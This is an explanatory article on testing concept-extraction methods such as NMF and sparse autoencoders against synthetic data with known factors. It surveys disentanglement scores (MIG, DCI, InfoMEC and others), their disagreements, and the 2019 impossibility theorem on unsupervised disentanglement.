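# Testing concept extraction on synthetic data with known factors, and what disentanglement research says about such tests

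## Why concept extraction is tested on data with known factors

Concept extraction methods interpret a trained neural network by splitting the numbers it computes between input and output into parts that should each correspond to a separate concept, such as a colour, a texture or the presence of a wheel. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance. They use the results to explain why a classifier mistook one object for another, or to find out what a large vision model has learned.

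The results of concept extraction are hard to check because nobody has a list of the concepts inside a trained network. Researchers therefore also test the methods on synthetic data, which they generate from quantities they choose, called ground-truth factors. They then check whether the method recovers those factors. Researchers have used such tests for longer to study disentangled representations, which are learned representations in which each coordinate responds to one ground-truth factor. They spent about a decade building datasets and scores for these tests, and the scores turned out to be inconsistent with one another.

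### Concepts as directions

When an image passes through a vision network, each layer turns it into one or more vectors of numbers, called activations. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies DINOv2, a large vision model trained without labels. The version it studies produces 196 activations per image, one for each patch in a 14-by-14 grid, and each activation has 768 numbers.

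Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features stored along the two axes of a plane. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, although the features still have perpendicular directions and no information is lost. Most methods therefore look for concepts as directions in activation space instead of as single neurons. The assumption that each concept has its own direction may not always hold, because some language models appear to store the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture.

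Stack the activations of n inputs as the rows of a matrix A, with one column for each of the d activation dimensions. Concept extraction then means finding two matrices whose product comes close to A:

A ≈ ZD

Each row of the dictionary D is an atom, a direction that should stand for one concept. Each row of Z is the code of one input and contains the weight of each atom, so every activation is approximately a weighted sum of atoms. The method chooses Z and D to make the squared reconstruction error ‖A − ZD‖² small, subject to some constraint. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that the existing methods all fit this form. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) wrote in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that the methods "only differ in their constraints".

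| Method | Constraint | How it rebuilds an activation | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE (k-means clustering) | Each row of Z has a single 1 and is otherwise 0 | As the centre of one cluster | Cannot combine concepts |
| ICE (principal component analysis, PCA) | Atoms are perpendicular and have length 1 | As a sum with weights of either sign | Overlooks concepts that are the same in every input |
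| CRAFT (non-negative matrix factorisation, NMF) | No negative entries in Z or D | As a sum of parts, with nothing subtracted | Needs non-negative activations |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | A small network computes Z from A, with at most k non-zero entries per row | As a sum of a few atoms from a large dictionary | Dictionaries differ between training runs |

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which cuts the images of one class into segments at three resolutions, runs each segment through an image classifier and clusters the activations. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) replaced the segments with plain image crops and the clustering with NMF, so that one crop can contain several concepts.

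In the ICE paper, *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) tried k-means, PCA and NMF within one framework and preferred NMF. PCA preserved the network's predictions best, but NMF came close and gave concepts that people found easier to interpret.

The constraints affect reconstruction error. On ResNet50, a standard image classifier, Fel, Boutin and colleagues measured a relative reconstruction error of 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. PCA's error is the lowest because no other method with the same number of atoms can have a lower squared error. SAEs came later and are popular in large part because they can be trained on hundreds of millions of activations with ordinary deep-learning software. The common TopK SAE keeps the k largest code values for each input and sets the rest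 to zero.

### Recovery up to order and scale

Many different dictionaries can give the same small reconstruction error. For any invertible matrix R, replacing the codes Z with ZR and the dictionary D with R⁻¹D leaves the product ZD unchanged, so the error is also unchanged.

Reconstruction error cannot show whether a dictionary's atoms match the factors in the data, as a two-dimensional example illustrates. Suppose the data have two factors, size and brightness, and the network stores size along the horizontal axis and brightness along the vertical one. An object of size 3 and brightness 1 then has the activation (3, 1). A dictionary with the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives it the code (3, 1). A second dictionary, rotated by 45 degrees, has the atoms (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) and gives it the code (2.83, 1.41). Up to rounding, both dictionaries reconstruct this and every other point in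 the plane exactly. If the size increases to 4 and the brightness stays the same, only one code value changes in the first dictionary, from 3 to 4. In the second, both change, to 3.54 and 2.12, because each atom mixes size and brightness.

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, give the exact condition that the rotated dictionary violates. Write z for the vector of K factor values behind an input and e for its activation. The method returns a matrix M whose rows are the discovered directions, so that Me is the code. The method identifies the factors if it is guaranteed to return an M such that

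Me = PSz for every z,

where P is a permutation matrix, which only reorders entries, and S is an invertible diagonal matrix, which only rescales them. Each code value must follow one factor and nothing else. Order and scale are exempt because the data cannot settle them: doubling an atom and halving its code values changes nothing. The same goes for the sign. As Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, point out, an object's position could just as well run from right to left as from left to right. The word "guaranteed" matters too, since a single lucky run does not make a method identifiable.

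A method's constraint can single out the right dictionary, provided that the data suit it. PCA identifies the factors if they are uncorrelated, lie along perpendicular directions and have unequal variances. If size and brightness instead have equal variances, the data vary equally in every direction, and PCA cannot distinguish the true axes from rotated ones. Independent component analysis (ICA), which searches for statistically independent codes, does not need perpendicular directions, but it does need independent factors, at most one of which can be Gaussian.

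NMF always excludes the rotated dictionary because one of that dictionary's atoms, (0.71, −0.71), contains a negative number. But if size is always between half and twice the brightness, the atoms (2, 1) and (1, 2) also rebuild every point without negative numbers, and NMF may return them instead of the true axes. NMF's non-negativity requirement is an inductive bias, an assumption that makes a method favor one solution among many that fit equally well. A 2019 impossibility theorem from disentanglement research showed more generally that unsupervised recovery of the factors has no guarantee without further assumptions.

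### More factors than dimensions

The example had as many factors as dimensions. Real networks probably represent far more features than their layers have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The feature directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so measuring one feature also picks up some of the others.

Shi and colleagues work through a case with three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, with strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. Setting negative readings to zero recovers all three values exactly. If all three are active with equal strength, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as for an input with no active features. Superposition therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

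This is the main reason dictionaries are usually larger than the activation dimension, d. PCA and ordinary ICA return at most d directions, too few to give each feature its own. Fel, Lubana and colleagues by default gave their dictionaries five times as many atoms as dimensions, or 3,840 for DINOv2. Researchers choose the number of atoms, so it is not a count of the concepts in the network.

When factors outnumber dimensions, no single matrix M can undo the mixing, so the encoder has to be non-linear. Recovery still counts as successful if the atoms and codes match the factors up to order and scale.

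### What reconstruction, stability and interpretability leave open

Without ground truth, researchers judge dictionaries by other properties, most commonly reconstruction. A dictionary can reconstruct data fairly well while missing the true directions, in high dimensions as well as in toy examples in the plane. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and trained SAEs with the same number of atoms as directions. Several types of SAE explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. When all directions were active equally often, two of these types had atoms close to only 3 of the 3,200 directions, according to Shi and colleagues.

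Another property is run-to-run stability, or how closely dictionaries or codes from separate training runs agree. Fel and colleagues pair up the atoms of two dictionaries to make the average cosine similarity as high as possible, and report that average. For TopK SAEs on DINOv2 it was 0.54, compared with more than 0.92 for two variants of NMF. Fel and colleagues take a value near 0.5 to mean, as a first approximation, that half of the concepts return in a second run and half are new. But the average would be the same if every atom had shifted moderately.

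Stability is necessary for identifiability, because two runs that both recover the true factors up to order and scale must also agree with each other up to order and scale. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call stability a prerequisite that researchers can measure on real data. Stability is not sufficient, because a method can return the same wrong answer every time. For example, PCA returns the same perpendicular axes on every run even when the true directions are 60 degrees apart, so at least one of those axes must be wrong.

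A stable dictionary does not ensure stable codes either. With the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), an encoder can represent the point (1, 1) as the third atom alone or as the sum of the first two. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello prove more generally that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well and still activate different atoms on some inputs.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether ACE concepts look coherent to people by showing participants six images and asking for the odd one out. Participants chose correctly 99 per cent of the time for ACE concepts and 97 per cent for concepts that people had labelled by hand. The clusters therefore look coherent, but coherent clusters need not correspond to factors. Given red and blue squares and circles, a clustering method may return four groups, each easy to name, without isolating either colour or shape. A concept that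 makes sense to a viewer may also play no part in the network's decision, a risk that the CRAFT paper raises.

Automated scores, which test how well a verbal description predicts when an atom is active, have a similar weakness. Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of their SAEs at random starting values, or kept them close to those values, and trained the rest on real language-model activations. Shi and colleagues quote a score of 0.87 for these controls, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

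### What a test on known factors can establish

Synthetic data make it possible to compare the extracted concepts with the factors that generated the data. Leemann and colleagues argue that if a method cannot recover known components, nothing indicates that it is reliable where the components are unknown. Failure on synthetic data is therefore strong evidence against a method, provided the synthetic case is easier than the real one. SAEs, for example, are designed for data in which only a few factors are active at a time, so failure on data whose factors are all always active is weaker evidence against them.

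Success is weaker evidence, because its value depends on how closely the data resemble real activations. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial activations, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions when all features were active equally often. When a few features were common and most were rare, which is arguably more realistic, no type of SAE recovered more than 43 per cent.

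Test results also depend on where researchers plant the factors, and there are three options. The first is to put them in the picture. Fel, Lubana and colleagues made collages of four objects, such as different gems, ran them through trained vision models and checked whether some atom became active whenever a given object was present. This design is attractive because the activations come from a real network. However, the researchers know only which objects are in the picture, not how the network represents them. It may represent a gem as a colour plus an outline, or barely represent it at all, and a low score is then partly due to the network. Shi and colleagues describe a similar result from a study of chess-playing networks. Classifiers trained with labels had trouble reading 6 of 15 strategy concepts from the activations, and the SAEs did worst on those same concepts.

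Alternatively, researchers can leave out the network and build the activation vectors themselves by choosing the directions, drawing the factor values and adding up the results. Korznikov and colleagues used this approach, as does SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Both the true atoms and the true codes are then available for comparison, and a failure cannot be due to a network. But the data are built to satisfy the assumption that concepts are directions. The designer also chooses how often features occur and which occur together, and nobody knows these facts for a trained network.

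The remaining option is to make a single edit to an image, as in the image pairs of the synCUB and synCOCO datasets. If one atom stands for the edited attribute, its code value should change between the two images while most others stay the same. Unlike collages or artificial vectors, the edited images remain close to ordinary photographs. But researchers know only the factor they changed, so the test cannot show whether the rest of the dictionary is right. The test also requires that the edit change nothing else. Turning a bird's wing from brown to blue may also alter the shading around it, and some codes will then change for a reason that the label does not record.

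## How agreement with known factors is scored

For each input, a test on known factors gives the factor values the researchers chose and the code the method returned. Researchers have proposed many scores for comparing the two. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2020) reviews about a dozen from disentanglement research and sorts them by three properties of a representation. A representation is modular if each latent, or coordinate of the code, responds to a single factor. It is compact if each factor affects a single latent, and explicit if a predictor can recover the factor values from the code.

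Two small examples help compare the scores. The first, the split code, represents two independent factors, A and B. Latents 1 and 2 each contain a full copy of A, and latent 3 contains B. This code is modular and explicit but not compact. The second, the mixed code, is the 45-degree rotated dictionary from the size-and-brightness example, with independent factors of equal variance. Both latents depend equally on both factors, so the code is neither modular nor compact. It is still explicit, because adding and subtracting the two latents recovers size and brightness.

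### FactorVAE, MIG and SAP

The FactorVAE score, named after a model, is based on which latent varies least when one factor is held constant. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, drew batches of 64 images that shared the value of one factor and varied in the others. For each batch, they divided the variance of every latent by that latent's variance over the whole dataset and recorded which latent had the lowest result. They used 10,000 batches to find, for each latent, which factor was most often constant when that latent was lowest. The score is the share of 5,000 further batches in which this rule correctly predicts the constant factor.

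The split code scores 1, because latents 1 and 2 both point to A. The mixed code scores 0.5, which is chance for two factors. But partial mixing may not lower the score. Suppose latent 1 is 0.7A + 0.3B and latent 2 is 0.3A + 0.7B. Latent 1 always varies less than latent 2 when A is constant, and the reverse is true when B is constant, so the score is still 1.

Sparse codes cause a different problem. An atom that fires on 1 per cent of images does not fire at all in about half of 64-image batches, so its variance in those batches is zero whichever factor is held constant. Locatello and colleagues excluded latents with a variance below 0.05, but that rule could remove rare atoms that match a factor perfectly.

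*Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) introduced the mutual information gap, or MIG. The mutual information I(c; z) is the amount by which knowing latent c reduces the uncertainty about factor z. The entropy H(z) is the total uncertainty about that factor. For K factors,

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(c₍₁₎; zₖ) − I(c₍₂₎; zₖ)] / H(zₖ)

where c₍₁₎ and c₍₂₎ are the latents with the highest and second-highest mutual information with factor zₖ. The subtraction lowers the score when several latents contain the same factor.

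In the split code, latents 1 and 2 each remove all uncertainty about A, so the MIG for A is (H − H)/H = 0. The MIG for B is 1, and the average is 0.5. If B also had two copies, the average would be 0, the same as for the mixed code, so MIG cannot distinguish a clean split from a complete mixture.

MIG can also fail to detect that one latent mixes several factors. Suppose A and B are digits from 0 to 9, and one latent equals 10A + B while all others are constant. That latent determines both factors, yet the MIG is 1 if mutual information is computed exactly.

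Separated attribute predictability (SAP) applies the same subtraction to prediction scores. Researchers predict each factor's value from one latent at a time, usually with a linear model, and subtract the second-best score from the best. The split code again gets 0 for A and 1 for B.

MIG and SAP can both penalise a sensible encoding. Representing an angle without a jump between 360° and 0° takes two latents, such as its sine and cosine. Carbonneau and colleagues measured a MIG of 0 and a SAP of 0.6 for this encoding, although each latent depended on only one angle.

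### DCI and InfoMEC

DCI reports disentanglement, completeness and informativeness separately, which correspond to modularity, compactness and explicitness. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, set out the calculation. Researchers train a predictor of each factor from the whole code and record Rᵢⱼ, the relative importance of latent i for factor j. The importances for each factor add up to 1. With L latents and K factors, the disentanglement of latent i is

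Dᵢ = 1 + Σₖ Pᵢₖ log_K Pᵢₖ, where Pᵢₖ = Rᵢₖ / Σₘ Rᵢₘ

and the overall score D is an average weighted by each latent's total importance:

D = Σᵢ ρᵢDᵢ, where ρᵢ = (1/K) Σₖ Rᵢₖ

The completeness of factor j is

Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log_L Rᵢⱼ

and C is the plain average over factors. Informativeness is 1 minus the prediction error.

In the split code, the importances of the three latents are (½, ½, 0) for A and (0, 0, 1) for B. Each latent matters for only one factor, so D = 1. Completeness for A is

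C_A = 1 + ½ log₃ ½ + ½ log₃ ½ = 1 − log₃ 2 ≈ 0.37

Completeness for B is 1, so C is about 0.68. The 70/30 mixture got a perfect FactorVAE score, but its D is only 0.12 with a linear predictor.

Eastwood and colleagues also connected DCI to identifiability. Suppose the code has as many latents as factors and the predictor is linear. If D, C and I are all 1, then the standardised code equals the standardised factors up to order and sign. High informativeness alone does not guarantee this, since the mixed code has I = 1 and D = 0.

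The score depends on the predictor. When Carbonneau and colleagues copied each factor into two latents, completeness was 0.7 with a random forest and 1.0 with a lasso, a linear model that pushes small weights to zero. A lasso can put all its weight on one copy, so the score doesn't reflect the other. The lasso version also gave disentanglement and completeness scores above 0.3 when the codes were pure noise.

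Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, proposed InfoMEC partly to avoid this dependence. They compute the share of factor k's entropy that latent j removes:

Nₖⱼ = I(cⱼ; zₖ) / H(zₖ)

For each latent, they divide its largest N by the sum of its N values over all factors. The average of these ratios over latents, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is InfoM:

InfoM = (average ratio − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

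InfoC does the same for each factor across latents, with L in place of K. InfoE measures how well a linear model predicts the factors from the whole code. In the split code, each latent carries information about only one factor, so InfoM is 1. The ratios for A and B are ½ and 1, and their average is 0.75, so InfoC is (0.75 − ⅓)/(1 − ⅓) = 0.625.

Estimating mutual information also introduces error. Locatello and colleagues sorted the values of each latent into 20 bins. Hsu and colleagues found that the result depends strongly on the binning, and for continuous latents they instead estimate mutual information from the distances between neighbouring data points.

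| Score | Split code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 1 | 0.5 (chance) |
| MIG | 0.5 | 0 |
| SAP | 0.5 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 0 |
| DCI completeness | 0.68 | 0 |
| DCI informativeness | 1 | 1 |
| InfoM (modularity) | 1 | 0 |
| InfoE (explicitness) | 1 | 1 |
| InfoC (compactness) | 0.63 | 0 |

### One factor spread over a large dictionary

Disentanglement researchers designed these scores for codes with about ten latents. If a dictionary has 3,840 atoms, as Fel and colleagues' dictionaries for DINOv2 do, and spreads one factor evenly over several of them, the MIG for that factor is 0 whether two atoms share it or ten. DCI completeness is 1 − log_L m, where L is the number of atoms in the dictionary and m is the number that share the factor. This gives 0.92 for two atoms and 0.72 for ten. In a code with only ten latents, two latents sharing the factor would give 0.70, so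 completeness values are not comparable between dictionaries of different sizes. The factor's contribution to InfoC is easier to compare, at about 0.50 for two atoms and 0.10 for ten.

DCI disentanglement and InfoM stay at 1 as long as none of these atoms responds to another factor. Hsu and colleagues point out that a code with more active latents than factors cannot be both perfectly modular and perfectly compact, and they prioritize modularity. That choice seems right for a large dictionary, since a concept split across several atoms is still readable, unlike an atom that mixes concepts.

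Atoms that match no labelled factor are harder to score. A test may have labels for six factors while most atoms respond to something else in the images. DCI disentanglement gives such atoms little weight because they contribute little to predicting the factors. InfoM weights every active atom equally, so many atoms that each carry a little information about several factors can lower the score.

Informativeness tends to rise with the number of latents. On MPI3D, a set of robot-arm photographs with seven factors, Eastwood and colleagues measured an informativeness of 0.92 for an autoencoder with 7 latents and 1.0 for one with 100. A high score for a large dictionary is therefore weak evidence that its individual atoms match factors.

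### Matching atoms to known directions

Researchers who built the activations themselves usually score the atoms by cosine similarity with the true directions, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They find the best one-to-one pairing with the Hungarian algorithm, then average the similarity over the pairs, as Fel and colleagues did between training runs. Researchers who know only the factor values can instead match atoms to factors by the absolute correlation between code values and factor values. The average of these correlations is called the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), though some researchers also use that name for the average cosine.

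One-to-one matching lowers the score when a single atom represents two factors, because only one of them can be matched to that atom and the other must be matched to a worse one. Extra atoms do not lower the score. The split code has an MCC of 1 even though latent 2 is unmatched, and a dictionary with six good atoms and thousands of useless ones could also reach 1 on six factors.

Matching also penalizes mixing only lightly. The mixed code has an MCC of 0.71, although each latent contains equal parts of both factors. The 70/30 mixture has an MCC of 0.92 but a DCI disentanglement of 0.12, so an MCC of 0.9 does not rule out substantial mixing.

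Correlation also understates nonlinear relationships, as Hsu and colleagues note. If a factor follows a normal distribution and a latent equals its cube, the latent determines the factor exactly but correlates with it at only 0.77. The lower score is fair if the test requires recovery up to scale, but not if any one-to-one relabelling of the values is acceptable.

Some researchers square the cosines, which changes what a threshold means. In *From Core to Detail*, Galperin and Köthe (2026) compared separate training runs this way and counted a direction as stable if its average squared cosine was at least 0.5. For a single pair of directions, that corresponds to an angle of at most 45 degrees.

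Nearest-neighbour matching is looser because it pairs each factor with the closest atom, even if that atom is already paired with another factor. The score falls when a factor has no close atom, but it may not fall when one atom merges two factors. A larger dictionary is also more likely to contain a close match by chance, especially in few dimensions.

### Scoring when an atom fires

Cosine similarity evaluates the dictionary and leaves out the encoder, which decides when each atom becomes active. Researchers can evaluate the encoder with F1, treating an active atom as a prediction that a factor is present. Precision is the share of the atom's activations that occur when the factor is present. Recall is the share of the factor's appearances on which the atom fires. F1 combines them:

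F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a factor appears in 100 of 1,000 images and two atoms each fire on a different half of those 100. Each atom has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. Splitting a factor across atoms therefore lowers F1, as does firing on the wrong inputs. F1 does not measure whether the code value follows the strength of the factor. It can also be high for an uninformative atom when the factor is common. An atom that fires on every image has an F1 of 0.95 for a factor present in 90 per cent of them. The soft identifiability benchmark uses a related score, the best accuracy that a threshold on a single atom can reach.

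The overlap of active sets evaluates all atoms on one input, whereas F1 evaluates one atom over many inputs. After matching atoms to factors, researchers divide the number of factors that are both present and detected by the number that are present, detected or both. If A, B and C are present and the active atoms stand for A, B and D, the overlap is 2/4. Missing or extra atoms lower the overlap, but wrong code values do not. The choice of k also limits the overlap, so a TopK SAE that always activates 40 atoms cannot exceed 0.5 on inputs with 20 active factors. An error in matching atoms to factors carries over to every overlap computed from that matching.

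### Recent disagreements between scores

Carbonneau and colleagues tested whether the choice of score changes which model looks best. They trained variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image into a few noisy latents and reconstruct it from them. They used 36 configurations on each of two datasets and ranked the resulting models by each score. The rankings often agreed only weakly and sometimes ran in opposite directions, even for scores designed to measure the same property.

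In Hsu and colleagues' results, two scores that are both supposed to measure compactness rank the same two models in opposite orders. On average over four datasets, β-TCVAE, a VAE variant, scores 0.59 on InfoC, and their new autoencoder scores 0.50. On DCI completeness, β-TCVAE scores 0.27 and the new autoencoder scores 0.47.

A larger reversal appears on Shapes3D, a set of rendered rooms with six factors, including wall colour and object shape. Galperin and Köthe compared VAEs with entropy-ordered flows, invertible networks that have as many latents as the image has colour values. The AnnealedVAE scored higher than the flow with the stronger of two penalties on MIG (0.35 against 0.15), but lower on DCI (0.20 against 0.52). These gaps are much larger than the spread between training runs, which was at most 0.03. The flow may spread factors over several fairly pure latents, as in the split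 code, which would lower MIG without lowering DCI disentanglement.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, found an even wider spread between metrics for a single model on the same dataset. DIP-VAE-II, a VAE that penalises correlation between latents, scored 0.996 on the FactorVAE metric and 0.089 on MIG. Its DCI disentanglement was 0.867, though only two of the three runs gave a usable value. The high DCI suggests that the low MIG comes mainly from splitting factors across latents and less from mixing factors within a latent. The model had ten latents for six factors, so several latents could encode the same factor. β-VAE, another variant, scored higher on MIG (0.169) but lower on DCI (0.805).

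MIG values are often low, so a model can score much lower on MIG than on other metrics even when all of them rank models in the same order. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, trained an autoencoder that reconstructs images by removing noise step by step. Over ten runs on Shapes3D, it averaged 0.921 on FactorVAE, 0.828 on DCI and 0.218 on MIG. After they changed how the training loss weights different noise levels, all three averages rose, to 0.971, 0.932 and 0.399.

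An average over factors can hide a poor result on one of them. Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, trained models on shapes that varied in hue and size. A β-VAE had nearly the same average InfoM as their own method and a higher average InfoE. But its best latent for hue removed only 67 per cent of the uncertainty about hue, against 89 per cent for their method. The β-VAE did better on size, with 87 per cent against 78.

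### Matching directions that have no causal effect

An SAE atom can point in the direction of a known factor and still never become active when that factor is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested how often this happens in a toy model. Bal trained a small network to compress 32 sparse features into 8 dimensions. The network represented 22 features well and dropped the other ten. Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 atoms on the compressed activations and matched each of the 22 features to the atom with the highest absolute cosine similarity. A feature counted as recovered if that similarity was at least 0.90.

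Bal checked each feature and its matched atom with two interventions. The ablation test activates one feature alone, sets the matched atom's code value to zero, and measures how much the feature's output falls compared with changes in the other outputs. The steering test switches the atom on while the feature is absent and measures how much the feature's output rises.

In the SAE with k = 4, all 22 features passed the cosine threshold, but for two of them the matched atom never fired when the feature was present, so ablating it had no effect. In a deliberately poor SAE with k = 13, the same happened for 17 of the 22 matched pairs. The abstract overstates this result by describing it as up to 77 per cent of the features that passed the threshold. The 17 are counted from all matched pairs, and Bal names only one of them, with a cosine of 0.92, as having passed.

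In SAEs with k = 13, an average of only 11 per cent of the features passed the threshold across three training runs. A dictionary of 128 random directions in 8 dimensions would do about as well. So most of the 17 inactive atoms were poor matches to begin with, and unsurprisingly had no effect.

A second, fully reproducible run gives firmer evidence. In that run, 2 of 22 recovered features had inactive atoms at k = 4, and 3 of 18 did at k = 13. The cosines of these five feature-atom pairs ranged from 0.986 to 0.9998. All five arose because the network had stored two features in almost exactly opposite directions and the SAE had learned one atom for both. Since SAE code values cannot be negative, the atom fired for one feature and never for the other. Ablating the atom therefore failed for the second feature, but steering it by forcing its code value below zero still strongly raised that feature's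 output.

The scoring rule contributed to this result. Nearest-neighbour matching let two features share an atom, and the unsigned cosine treated opposite directions as equal. Ignoring the sign is reasonable for PCA, whose code values can be negative, but not for an SAE. A signed cosine would have exposed all five cases, and so would counting how often the atom fires when the feature is present.

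The audit is a toy study by one author, with a single training run per SAE in the second round and features tested one at a time. The number of features that passed at k = 13 also changed greatly between rounds, so the rates are not reliable estimates for larger models. Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 small, an early language model, on 83 concepts. Only seven passed a lower threshold of 0.5, and for one of those seven the matched atom never fired. The concept directions were estimated from example prompts, so a poor match could be due to either the estimate or the SAE.

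## The 2019 impossibility theorem and the study of thousands of models

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that no method can be guaranteed to recover the factors if it learns from unlabelled data alone and assumes nothing about how the factors produce the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models to test how well the leading methods of the time worked in practice.

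### What the theorem states

The theorem treats data as the product of two steps. The first step draws a vector of factor values z from a probability distribution. The second step, called the generator, turns those values into an observation x, such as an image. There are four premises:

- There are at least two factors.
- The factors are independent and have a probability density, p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d), so they vary continuously.
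- The generator can be any function of the factors, with or without added noise.
- The method receives only the observations, without labels.

Under these premises, infinitely many one-to-one functions f scramble the factors z without changing their joint distribution. The scrambled factors f(z) are therefore still independent of one another, but each depends on every original factor (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j at almost every point).

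The scrambled factors can also describe the data, because a generator that unscrambles them and then runs the original generator produces the same images with the same probabilities. A representation that gives each factor in one set its own latent mixes the factors in the other set. It is impossible to tell from unlabelled images alone which set is the true one. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the result holds even with infinite data.

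The theorem's central idea appeared in 1999, when Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that independence is not enough to recover the sources in nonlinear ICA, where the mixing can be any nonlinear function. Locatello and colleagues credit this result and describe their main addition as an explicit way to build factors that are completely entangled with the original ones.

### The construction in numbers

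The proof builds f in four steps:

1. Replace each factor value with its percentile, which turns every factor into a uniform variable between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile with the value at that percentile of a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate the resulting vector so that every new coordinate mixes all the old ones.
4. Reverse the second step, then the first.

As a formula,

f(z) = F⁻¹(Φ(A Φ⁻¹(F(z))))

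where F contains the cumulative distribution functions of the factors, Φ is that of the standard Gaussian, and A is an orthogonal matrix without zero entries. F and Φ act on each coordinate separately, so only A mixes the factors. The rotation leaves the distribution unchanged because independent standard Gaussian variables form a round cloud of points, which looks the same from every direction.

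Suppose the factors are size and brightness, both uniform between 0 and 1. The first step then changes nothing. The table follows three objects through the other steps, with a rotation of 45 degrees.

| Object | Size, brightness | Gaussian values | After rotation | Scrambled factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90, 0.50 | 1.28, 0 | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.82, 0.82 |
| Smaller | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.25, 0 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.57, 0.57 |
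| Brighter | 0.90, 0.70 | 1.28, 0.52 | 0.54, 1.28 | 0.70, 0.90 |

Changing only the size or only the brightness changes both scrambled factors. But the scrambled factors fill the unit square evenly, just as the original factors do. Two researchers could therefore look at the same images and give the first object different values, (0.90, 0.50) and (0.82, 0.82), and no further image could show which was right. Other angles give other scrambled factors. For more than two factors, Locatello and colleagues give a formula for suitable matrices, with a parameter that can take infinitely many values.

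The theorem implies that a method cannot be right about both descriptions, so any method that recovers the true factors must have an inductive bias that favours them. It does not imply that every method fails on every dataset. Locatello and colleagues conclude that recovery requires assumptions about the model, which single out one solution, and assumptions about the data, under which that solution is the true one. Their proof covers only independent factors, although they expect a similar result for dependent ones. Because the proof assumes that the factors have a density, it also excludes categorical factors such as object shape.

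### The experiments of 2019

Most disentanglement methods at the time were VAEs with an extra penalty. An ordinary VAE maximises a reconstruction term minus a penalty on codes that stray from independent standard Gaussian variables. β-VAE multiplies that penalty by a number β greater than 1:

E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z|x) is the distribution of codes that the encoder produces for image x, p(z) is the standard Gaussian, and KL measures how much the two distributions differ. AnnealedVAE gradually increases the amount of information the code can carry, so that the encoder can learn one factor at a time. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise the total correlation, a measure of statistical dependence among the latents. DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II push the covariance matrix of the latents towards the identity matrix.

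Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models, running each of these six methods on seven datasets with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds per strength. Four of the datasets were the existing benchmarks dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D. The other three were versions of dSprites with random colours, noisy backgrounds or backgrounds cut from Munch's painting *The Scream*. All models had the same network architecture and ten latents. The researchers used six metrics and computed more than 150,000 scores. The extended version of the study covered more than 14,000 models, eight datasets and seven metrics.

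During training, a VAE samples each code from a distribution with a mean and a variance, but researchers usually use the mean as the representation afterwards. Stronger penalties generally reduced the dependence among sampled latents, as their designers intended, but increased it among the means. DIP-VAE-I was the exception, since it penalises correlation between the means directly. Even complete independence would not have been enough to show that a model had recovered the true factors, because the scrambled factors in the theorem are also independent.

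On average, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the remaining 41 per cent was due to the random seed. In many cases, a lucky run with a poor penalty strength beat an unlucky run with a good one. Locatello and colleagues concluded that seeds and hyperparameters matter more than the method. These figures support that for the two combined, but the seed alone explained only slightly more of the variance than the method did. Locatello and colleagues also fixed the six penalty strengths in advance, and other values might have favoured some methods.

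Such variation would matter less if researchers could recognise the good runs without labels. Locatello and colleagues compared the disentanglement scores with quantities that need no labels, including the reconstruction error, the training objective and the estimated total correlation. They found some correlations but no pattern clear enough to use for selecting models.

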